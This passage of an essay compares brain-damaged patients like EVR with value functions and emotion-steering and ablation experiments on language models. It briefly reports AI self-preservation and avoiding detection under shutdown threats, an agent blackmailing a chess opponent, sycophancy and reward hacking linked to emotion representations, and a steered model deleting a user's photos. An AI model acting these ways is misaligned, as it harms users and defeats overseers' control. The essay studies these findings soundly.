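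With the same estimates, the program can learn from a mistake immediately, before anyone grades the report. Suppose it later makes a bad choice in step 2 and ends up with a hopeless draft, which it has learned to value at 0. The difference is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9.

### Learning only from the final result

The alternative is to grade only the finished report and give every step the same credit or blame. If nine good steps and a terrible one produce a bad report, training discourages all ten. Over many reports the errors average out, because good steps appear more often in successful reports than in failed ones.

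Averaging takes time, though. Suppose that one way of starting a report leads to success 55 percent of the time and another 45 percent. The program would have to try each about 200 times before the difference was twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. With an accurate value function, it could compare the two after a few steps of each. It would have to learn that function first, so it would save less time early on.

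Against this background, Sutskever conceded to Patel that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. He still expected value functions to be useful. Patel mentioned a doubt raised in the paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The doubt was that value functions might be too hard to learn for long chains of reasoning. Sutskever answered that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

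The concession weakens the argument from the patient more than it may seem to. A man can't lose his life savings 200 times to find out which business partners to trust, so if he learns "more slowly", he may never learn. A program can fail thousands of times in training and use up little more than computing time. Something that people can't do without may therefore be only a convenience for a machine. The exceptions are jobs that nobody can rehearse or grade quickly, such as running a company for ten years, where an agent would be in much the same position as the man.

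### How closely somatic markers fit

Somatic markers resemble a value function in that both come from experience, attach to situations, and mark an option as good or bad before its consequences arrive. For example, the woman whose brother-in-law dented her car has learned to assign a low value to lending it.

But emotions may also determine what counts as a reward. Patel wasn't sure whether to call evolved drives a value function or a reward function, and these are different things in the formula. If a man no longer enjoyed or minded anything, every r would be about zero. His value function could be accurate, and he would still have no reason to prefer one option to another.

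Sutskever also says emotions make people tire of one reward and pursue another, so he calls them "semi-RL agents" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). He said this while worrying that a very powerful system might pursue even a sensible goal too single-mindedly. A value function wouldn't prevent that, since it only helps an agent get more reward.

A value function can explain some of the time spent at the sock drawer, if it covers the option of continuing to think. Suppose any pair of socks is worth 10 points and γ is 0.99 per minute. Choosing now is worth 10, but choosing after an hour is worth 10 × 0.99^60, or about 5.5. Even if an hour's thought found a pair worth 11, waiting would be worth only about 6. A man who had a good estimate of every pair and compared them with one another, but never compared choosing with waiting, could stand there all morning.

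The update rule fits the laboratory results less well. In the simpler reversal experiments, people with vmPFC damage learned the first rule normally and had trouble only when it changed. Lowering α would slow learning of both the first rule and the new one, so a model of their problem would need at least one part besides a value function that updates slowly.

### Machines with something to lose

The computer scientist Rosalind Picard made the argument about competence long before Sutskever did. Picard's book *Affective Computing* (1997) used Damasio's patients as a reason to think that computers may need something like emotion to make good decisions. The book gave its name to a field that has since developed in a somewhat different direction. *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (Nerantzi, 2025) describes affective computing as now inferring people's emotions from signals such as their voices, faces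 and heartbeats, and responding appropriately. A customer service program that detects anger may be useful, but building one doesn't test whether having emotions would help it make decisions.

Kingson Man and Damasio returned to the idea of machines with feelings in 2019. They started from homeostasis, the process that keeps a living thing's temperature, blood sugar and so on within the limits it needs to survive. According to *Artificial consciousness*, a review of research on conscious machines, they think a machine with a similar process could gain a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its own behavior. In a simple version, a robot might aim to keep its battery at 80 percent and earn reward for closing the gap between its current charge and that target. Charging from 30 to 50 percent would close 20 points of a 50-point gap.

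This would supply the r in the formula. A robot that learned to value places with a power outlet would also have a V, and nobody would have to grade its work. That could help a robot that has to look after itself somewhere its designers didn't foresee. The benefit to a program that drafts contracts is less clear, since it has no body to protect and its developers can already reward it for good contracts.

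A machine with something to lose may also be harder to control. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) counts self-preservation among the things such a machine would gain, but a machine that protects itself has a reason to resist being switched off. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown might only teach it to avoid detection, and a machine that cared about its own survival would have more reason to do so. *Artificial consciousness* reports a different objection, that a conscious machine might be able to suffer, and cites a researcher who wants a moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050.

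### The comparison with sociopaths

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, made the moral argument in *Science Robotics*. They argue that researchers in artificial empathy have focused on recognizing and acting out emotions, and that overlooking feeling promotes sociopathic behavior. In their view, preventing such behavior requires machines that are both vulnerable and fully empathic.

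Later simulations tested part of this idea. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained simple agents that each had to maintain their own well-being. Some could observe a partner's internal state. For others, the partner's distress directly worsened their own state. In all three environments, agents helped each other only when their states were directly linked. Needing to maintain their own well-being was therefore not enough to make agents help, even when they could observe a partner's distress.

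The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the link made a partner's distress bad for the agent, so the agent benefited from helping. A designer could create the same incentive without appealing to empathy, by including the partner's well-being in the agent's reward. The simulations therefore support giving agents a reason to help, but they don't show that the reason has to be a feeling.

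*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a follow-up, found that agents also became helpful as they learned to read a partner's state from its outward expressions. This is closer to how people read each other, but it lets an agent ease its own discomfort without helping its partner. For example, an agent bothered by the sound of crying could close the door instead of feeding the baby.

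Nerantzi accepts part of the comparison with psychopaths. AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both can find effective ways to reach their goals. But psychopaths are sentient and could in principle have these emotions, whereas nobody has shown that an AI agent can feel anything. Nerantzi also limits the comparison to calculating psychopaths who can hold down a job, leaving out impulsive and violent ones.

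The comparison also leaves out motives. A swindler feels no guilt, but he cheats people because he wants their money. An AI agent's goals come from its training and instructions, and it need not want money or status. It becomes dangerous when its goal conflicts with someone's interests and nothing restrains it. In one of Nerantzi's examples, an agent blackmails its opponent to win at chess. Guilt would stop many people from doing that, but a well-designed objective that ruled out blackmail could stop the agent too. Nerantzi cites philosophers who make a related point about psychopaths, that empathy is not the only path to moral understanding.

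### Brain damage in early childhood

EVR had 35 years to learn how to treat people before his surgery. An AI agent without feelings never had feelings to learn from, so people whose frontal lobes were injured in infancy might be a closer parallel.

*The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner et al., 1990) describes two patients. G.K. had bleeding around his brain soon after birth. His IQ was 96 and four of his brothers had finished college, but in ten years he went to psychiatric hospitals 27 times and to prison eight times. When an attendant on a locked ward restricted him, he escaped, scratched the attendant's car, signed his name and went back inside. The other patient, M.H., was hit by a car when she was four. She grew up to be violent toward her family and neglected her baby. Neither patient showed much empathy or remorse, and both felt that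 other people had wronged them.

Unlike EVR, G.K. and M.H. also reasoned poorly about morality. On the dilemma about stealing a drug for a dying wife, G.K. reached the third stage of moral reasoning, below EVR's level. M.H. was at the first stage, and said that a man who stole the drug would go to jail and then "fry in the electric chair." Another test asked them to find four flaws in directions given to a lost driver, which required imagining how the driver would understand the directions. G.K. found two and M.H. found none.

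In 1999 the Iowa group reported two similar patients, a woman run over at 15 months and a man who had a tumor removed at three months. Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that adults like EVR mostly hurt themselves, while these two lied, stole and were sometimes violent, without apparent remorse. They did reasonably well on IQ tests but badly on the IGT, and their knowledge of moral rules was poor. Both came from stable homes and had siblings who behaved normally.

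So the children, who never had a working version of the damaged areas, fared worse than EVR, who lost them late. This makes sense if those areas help people learn from reward and punishment. EVR had finished most of that learning and could still state the rules, but the children may never have learned them. If so, an AI agent that lacks some signal during training might end up worse than one that loses the signal afterward.

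There are very few such patients, however. *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) covers all seven patients in the Iowa registry who were injured before about age five and met the study's other criteria. Two of them match the patients from 1999 in sex, cause and approximate age at injury, so they are almost certainly the same people. The first well-documented case dates from 1948, and a 2004 review found nine more, presumably including the two from 1999. Even if nobody else appears twice, that makes only 15 people.

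Six of the seven Iowa patients had severe social problems, compared with none of seven people who had damage elsewhere in the brain as children. This is better evidence than Price and colleagues' two cases, because those patients had come to psychiatrists for their behavior. But the psychologist who rated the Iowa patients knew what the study was about.

The exception was a nine-year-old girl who got along fairly well at school and at home. She had the worst damage of all seven to the part of the frontal lobe that Anderson and colleagues labeled ventromedial, though only on the right. Three of the patients with severe problems had no visible damage to that part. Perhaps damaged connections had cut it off in those three, and perhaps girls depend more on the left side, as Anderson and colleagues suggest. The girl was also young enough that problems could still appear later. Still, the pattern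 makes these patients doubtful evidence about the vmPFC in particular.

These patients are even worse evidence about a mind without feelings. Five of the seven had severely unstable emotions, and only three showed a marked lack of anxiety. Price and colleagues thought their patients' clumsy crimes set them apart from other people labeled sociopaths. A man who signs his own vandalism, for example, has little in common with an agent that calmly blackmails a chess opponent. Today's language models can explain moral rules very well, and in that respect they are more like EVR than like these patients.

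A later study found a more calculating kind of selfishness in people with early vmPFC damage. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* reports that they made more self-serving judgments that broke moral rules or harmed others. One thought it would be fine to lie on a resume or harm an annoying boss. The study recorded answers to questions rather than behavior, and such patients are still rare, but the result fits the moral argument better than G.K.'s behavior does.

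### People as a working example

The best argument for using human evidence in alignment, made by the AI researcher Alex Turner in 2022, doesn't depend on patients. Turner credited the way of thinking behind it to Quintin Pope, another researcher. Alignment theorists had spent years on imaginary agents, such as an idealized program meant to produce as many diamonds as possible, and had struggled to explain how such a program could come to care about diamonds. Turner pointed out that some people already care about diamonds. The process that made them care therefore exists and has an explanation, whereas a mechanism that has only been theorized may not exist.

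People were also the only known example of general intelligence with values. Turner concluded that researchers should find out how a person comes to care about things during a single lifetime, and return to the question whenever they learn something new about machine learning. Turner wanted to understand the process well enough to build something different with it, and did not argue that AI will treat people decently because people mostly treat one another that way. Pope compared this to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes.

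Critics replied that people behave well partly because they have roughly equal power, and that they treat weaker creatures such as farm animals much worse. Turner's supporters answered that some people do care about animals, and that researchers could study how they come to care. Another objection was that evolution had tuned human drives over an immense period, which no AI developer can repeat. Turner thought that this explained why people have the drives but not how they work, and that a developer would need to know only how they work.

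People's honesty also depends partly on their surroundings. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that social norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems as they do people. A man may return a lost wallet because he feels sorry for its owner or because he knows the neighbors are watching. A copy of his brain would have the second motive only if others were watching it too.

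Turner and Pope's argument is a good reason to study people, but a weak reason to rely on EVR. Turner and Pope wanted a step-by-step account of how values form. EVR's values had formed long before his surgery, and the damage was too extensive to tell which step had failed. The childhood patients are more relevant because something went wrong while they were learning to care about others, but their cases don't show what it was.

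Sutskever ran into the same difficulty. He finds it mysterious how evolution made people care about their standing with others, because no sense organ detects it. He considered whether genes mark a place in the brain whose activity a person will care about. He rejected this idea because some children lose half their brain and the functions of the missing regions move to the other half. But Price and colleagues found that early damage to both frontal lobes left lasting problems. The two findings are compatible if one healthy side can often compensate for the other, but two of the Iowa patients had severe social problems after damage to the right side alone.

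Turner's argument was also stronger in 2022 than it is now. AI agents can now do long and varied jobs, and researchers can inspect, alter and retrain them in ways that nobody could try on a person. Whether or not these agents have values in the full sense, studying them is a more direct way to learn what an artificial agent needs than studying patients with brain damage.

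## What tests on language models show

Researchers have given the card game to language models, so nobody has to guess from EVR's record how an artificial agent would play it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models and 120 people recruited at two Chinese universities in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. The models were GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek-R1. More capable models have since superseded all five.

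Language models have been trained on text about the Iowa Gambling Task (IGT), so Li and colleagues reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs. They kept the basic design but cut the game to 80 cards. All five models had higher net scores than the human participants. Every model except GPT-4o also scored close to two simple algorithms that have no emotions.

One of these algorithms, ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), usually takes the deck with the best average result so far, but now and then picks a deck at random. The other, upper confidence bound, gives each deck a score and takes the deck with the highest one:

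score = average + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of cards taken so far, n is the number taken from this deck, and c sets how strongly the program favors decks it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 50 and the program has taken 40 cards. A deck that has averaged $25 over 30 cards scores 25 + 50 × √(3.69 / 30), or about 42.5. A deck that has averaged $0 over four cards scores about 48, so the program draws from it again.

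A player can therefore do very well at this game by keeping good records and following a rule for when to explore. So the game is a poor test of whether an agent needs emotions, and a high score doesn't show whether the player has them.

The comparison with people was also uneven. Before every choice, each model received a written list of its earlier choices and their results. People saw only the result of each round and their running total, so they had to remember how each deck had performed. Li and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found that the language models relied more on accumulated past results than people did and chose the best-looking deck more consistently. A person with a complete written record would probably do the same. The models may also have recognized the famous experiment despite its new wording.

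In a second test, the models and another 120 people saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed the color of the box that hid a coin, and bet between 5 and 95 percent of their points. The models picked the more common color almost every time, more reliably than people did. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 percent of their points whatever the odds, while people bet much less when the split was only six to four.

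At those odds, a 95 percent bet multiplies a player's points by 0.6 × 1.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 1.19 on average, so it maximizes the expected score. But a player who made ten such bets and won six would have 1.95^6 × 0.05^4 of the original points left, which is less than a thousandth. Li and colleagues note that in people, failing to adjust bets to the odds is a sign of several psychiatric conditions. These models may have failed to adjust only because they were maximizing expected points. An agent that handled someone's savings this way would probably ruin that person, as EVR ruined himself, but perhaps for a different reason.

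### Decisions without emotion, or with a substitute

A model that plays well may not need emotion, or it may have learned something from human writing that serves the same function. A high score is consistent with both explanations. The model's training text includes many descriptions of dread, regret and relief, along with what people did next. To predict such text, a model has to learn how a frightened person behaves, and it might use that knowledge in its own choices.

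Researchers can try to separate the two by changing a model's apparent mood. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four small models imagine a scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. The models then played the Iowa Gambling Task (IGT). In an earlier study of people, happy players improved faster in the early rounds than sad ones. In the models, emotion made no significant difference on average.

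Anger did matter in some settings. After choosing badly in the first 20 rounds, one version of GPT-oss-20b was less likely to improve in the next 20 if it had been prompted to imagine an infuriating scene. This is a little like the behavior of the patients who kept going back to decks A and B. A version of Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier in the anger condition, but a similar version of GPT-oss-20b settled later. Neither change reliably led to worse choices.

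With only 18 games per setting, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also relied on the models' own ratings to confirm that each scene had produced the intended emotion, but a model can describe an angry scene and rate it as angry without being in any state that would influence its next choice of card.

### Adding an emotion signal

Other researchers change the model's internal state directly. A model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for sad passages and subtract the average for other passages to get a direction associated with sadness, often called an emotion vector. In steering, they add some multiple of this vector to the activations while the model is running.

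In a model with only two activations, (3, 4), the second number might represent sadness. Steering could increase sadness by changing the activations to (3, 6), and removing it would leave (3, 0). Real models have hundreds or thousands of activations, and an emotion direction usually involves many of them.

Researchers at Anthropic found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports that they showed these representations affect the model's preferences, its sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and its reward hacking (scoring well by an unintended shortcut). This is what one would expect if models had picked up a substitute for emotion, but it doesn't show that the substitute helps them decide well. An agent that cheats more in some emotion-like state would be better off without that state.

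The effects also vary between models. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that steering shifted how several small models responded to ultimatum game offers, in the direction seen in people. But in a game about escalating a conflict, several models' choices barely followed the human pattern or went against it.

The experiment most closely modeled on Damasio's patients is in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, by Jared Glover. He used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with a billion parameters. He first found 310 internal features that were active when the model read emotional text but hardly active when it read neutral text. When the model read about an experience, he saved the emotional pattern that distinguished that experience from others. When the model later faced a related choice, he added the pattern back to its activations.

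The choice was between a blue path, where earlier travelers had been hurt or delayed, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. Some versions of the prompt described what had happened to the travelers, and others did not. Each condition produced 40 usable answers:

| What the model received | Chose the safe path |
|---|---|
| Neither facts nor emotion vector | 20% |
| Emotion vector only | 22% |
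| Written facts only | 52% |
| Written facts and emotion vector | 80% |

Glover labels the model with only the written facts a "VMPFC patient" and the model with both the facts and the emotion signal a "healthy human." He concludes that the emotion signal turned knowledge into action, a step Damasio thought his patients could no longer make.

The results for each path order suggest a less dramatic explanation. This model strongly preferred blue and whichever option came first. When the blue path came first, it chose safely in 10 percent of answers with the facts alone and 70 percent with the vector added. Each order supplied half the answers, so the totals imply rates of about 95 and 90 percent when the red path came first. The vector therefore helped only when the model had to overcome both preferences to choose safely.

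A random vector of the same strength might have disrupted those habits too, but none of the four conditions included one. Glover also chose the strength by trying a range of values until the decisions changed. At that strength, roughly half of the model's responses digressed into unrelated stories. The "patient" was an intact model that had read some facts. It had not learned about the paths by trying them, the way IGT players learn about the decks.

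Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, came closer to creating a somatic marker. They asked models to write about visiting two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Then they had each model reprocess the same text, steering it toward a pleasant or unpleasant state only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

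The words were the same in every condition, and only the model's cache (the stored results of its earlier processing) differed. The models tended to choose a zone more often if its passages had come with pleasant steering and less often if the steering had been unpleasant. The effect grew with the strength of the steering and was much larger than for random directions. It was robust in five of the seven models tested.

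A hidden signal of good or bad, attached to an option during an earlier episode, can therefore influence a language model's later choice. This closely resembles what Damasio proposed for people, except that no body is involved. However, Berg and Kaiser added the signal themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that models normally create such signals or would decide badly without them.

The signal seems to reflect pleasantness as a property of the place, rather than a memory of how the model felt. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit. It was equally strong when the model had to predict the choice of a third person who had never been to either zone.

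### A bad decision caused by adding something

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) produced a combination of bad decisions and intact knowledge much like EVR's by adding a direction associated with pain to a language model's activations. People who cite EVR usually take that combination to mean that something is missing. The researchers extracted such a direction from 25 models and steered three of them with it while the models chose between buttons. They had first retrained these three because the originals tended to answer that an AI does not feel pain.

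A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 chose between two buttons, one that would permanently delete the user's poems and photos of their children and one that did nothing. Without steering, it never chose to delete them. With the pain direction added, it did so 75 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random directions of the same size and 3 percent for a fear direction. It still answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with the pain direction added, compared with 137 without steering.

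Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the model had lost its concern for consequences and look for the missing part. The same could happen with a patient such as K.M., whose diseased tissue, Hebb thought, did more harm than removing it.

The steered model's choices are also hard to interpret as preferences. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52 percent of prompts. Steering at half the strength had little effect on most choices, and at one and a half times the strength, the model's choices depended on which button came first. So the pain direction disrupted the model's decisions in a fairly specific way, but only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

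### Taking parts out

Ablation is the closest counterpart to a lesion, and it lets researchers run controls that no neurologist can run on a patient. They can test the same model before and after the damage, whereas nobody gave EVR the Iowa Gambling Task before his tumor. They can restore the missing part and check that the model recovers. They can also make a hundred copies of the model, remove a different random part of the same size from each, and check whether removing the part they are studying has a larger effect.

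Tagliabue and colleagues ablated pain, fear and negative-emotion directions, separately and in some combinations, in all 25 models. In their main method, they altered a model's weights so that it could no longer produce activation along the chosen direction, and confirmed that none remained. They then gave the models 100 conversations in which a user insulted, rejected or manipulated the model.

Removing the pain directions did not noticeably change behavior in 24 of the 25 models. The exception was a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which sometimes responded to hostility as if it were a joke. When a user told it that it thought and felt nothing, it replied, "That's a good one!" It responded this way in up to 26 of 100 conversations, but never before the removal or after the removal of a random direction.

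Tagliabue and colleagues warn against reading this as strong evidence that models don't need emotion. Neurologists study patients who have lost an ability they used to show, but these models showed no distress even before the ablation. Their replies mostly agreed with the user or denied that an AI has feelings, so the ablation had little to remove. The conversations also did not require planning or learning from losses.

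Khan and colleagues chose a task in which emotion should matter more, deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They removed a set of emotion directions from two small Qwen models. On a sample of tweets, accuracy fell by more than 9 percentage points in both models. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point.

That comparison was unfair because removing the emotion directions had changed the activations about 6 times as much as removing random ones in the smaller model, and about 23 times as much in the larger. After Khan and colleagues matched the size of the change, removing the emotion directions lowered scores by only 2.4 points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. On movie reviews, the extra drop was about 0.6 points in each model, which could be due to chance.

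The emotion directions also captured 41 to 67 percent of the direction that separates positive from negative texts in general, so removing "emotion" also removed much of the models' information about praise and complaint. A tumor operation that damages two neighboring functions poses the same problem, but in a model researchers can measure the overlap and could in principle design a more selective removal.

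### A lesion in a value function

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for something more like the value function that Sutskever discussed. They trained a small network to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using the model's activations from before it began to answer. Less than 1 percent of the activations in a layer were enough for the prediction. Xu and colleagues call the neurons with these activations "value neurons."

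The researchers then set the top 1 percent to zero, one layer at a time, in a Qwen model that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The model normally solved 75.2 percent of a set of math problems. Afterward, it solved between 1.2 and 37 percent, depending on the layer. When they set a random 1 percent to zero instead, it still solved 73 to 77 percent.

Xu and colleagues also tested the model's memory for facts after damaging the layer where damage did the least harm to math. Its score rose from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one test and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on another. Like EVR, the damaged model retained about as much factual knowledge as before but could no longer use its abilities to reach a goal.

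If value neurons estimate how well things are going, this is some of the most direct evidence that a language model can depend on such an estimate. It would not show that the estimate is emotional. Xu and colleagues took the neurons' names from brain research, but identified the neurons by whether they predicted correct answers.

The difference between the two kinds of test may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the ablation made each step of the model's reasoning slightly less reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step had a 2 percent chance of going wrong and that a math solution took 35 steps. Recall of a fact that takes one step would hardly change. A 35-step solution would be free of errors only 0.98^35, or 49 percent, of the time, and the math score would fall from 75.2 to about 37 percent, as it did in this layer.

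Ablating random neurons did not make the model clumsy, so the value neurons must be important for something. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may just be places where activations are unusually large. Setting those to zero could disrupt all later processing, whatever they normally do. Xu and colleagues also say that a predictor trained on other examples might pick out different neurons. A long task that requires no judgment about progress, such as copying a list according to a fixed rule, would help distinguish clumsiness from a lost value function.

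Better controls don't solve every problem with lesion studies. A model may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may not change its behavior even if the information matters. Ablation also produces activations the model never encountered in training, which may be why its performance collapses, rather than the loss of a particular function. Researchers also still have to decide what function to assign to the part they removed, and they can get this wrong. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes transistors whose removal stopped Donkey Kong but not the other two games tested, even though those transistors weren't specific to Donkey Kong.

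### Where a substitute could come from

Sutskever wondered whether a model could pick up the equivalent of human emotion from pre-training. The experiments suggest that it may partly do so. Tagliabue and colleagues could distinguish pain from related states about as well in base models, which have only been pre-trained, as in models with further training. Pre-training on human text therefore seems to be enough for a model to represent pain.

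Language models may need further training before they act on such representations. Berg and Kaiser examined successive versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B. Internal representations of pleasantness had almost no influence on the base model's choices, and only a small influence after the model had learned to imitate example answers. The influence appeared mainly during a later stage, when developers trained the model to favor the better of two answers. If this holds for other models, they learn to act on what they represent as good or bad largely through preference training, much as people and animals learn to do so through reward and punishment.

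AI agents manage long jobs, usually without a separate system for emotion. This is strong evidence against the idea that an agent without human feelings must end up like EVR. The agents may still have learned a substitute for those feelings, because they have been through the kinds of training that might produce one.

None of these ablation experiments tested a model on a long job with many small decisions. Researchers could remove the directions for good and bad from a capable agent, remove random directions of the same size from copies of it, and have them all run a simulated small business. If the first agent still knew its facts but spent its time on trivial choices, such as which brand of printer paper to buy, it would resemble EVR much more closely than any model in these studies does. If it ran the business as well as the copies did, the case for a substitute would be weaker, though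 the agent might have kept the same information elsewhere.
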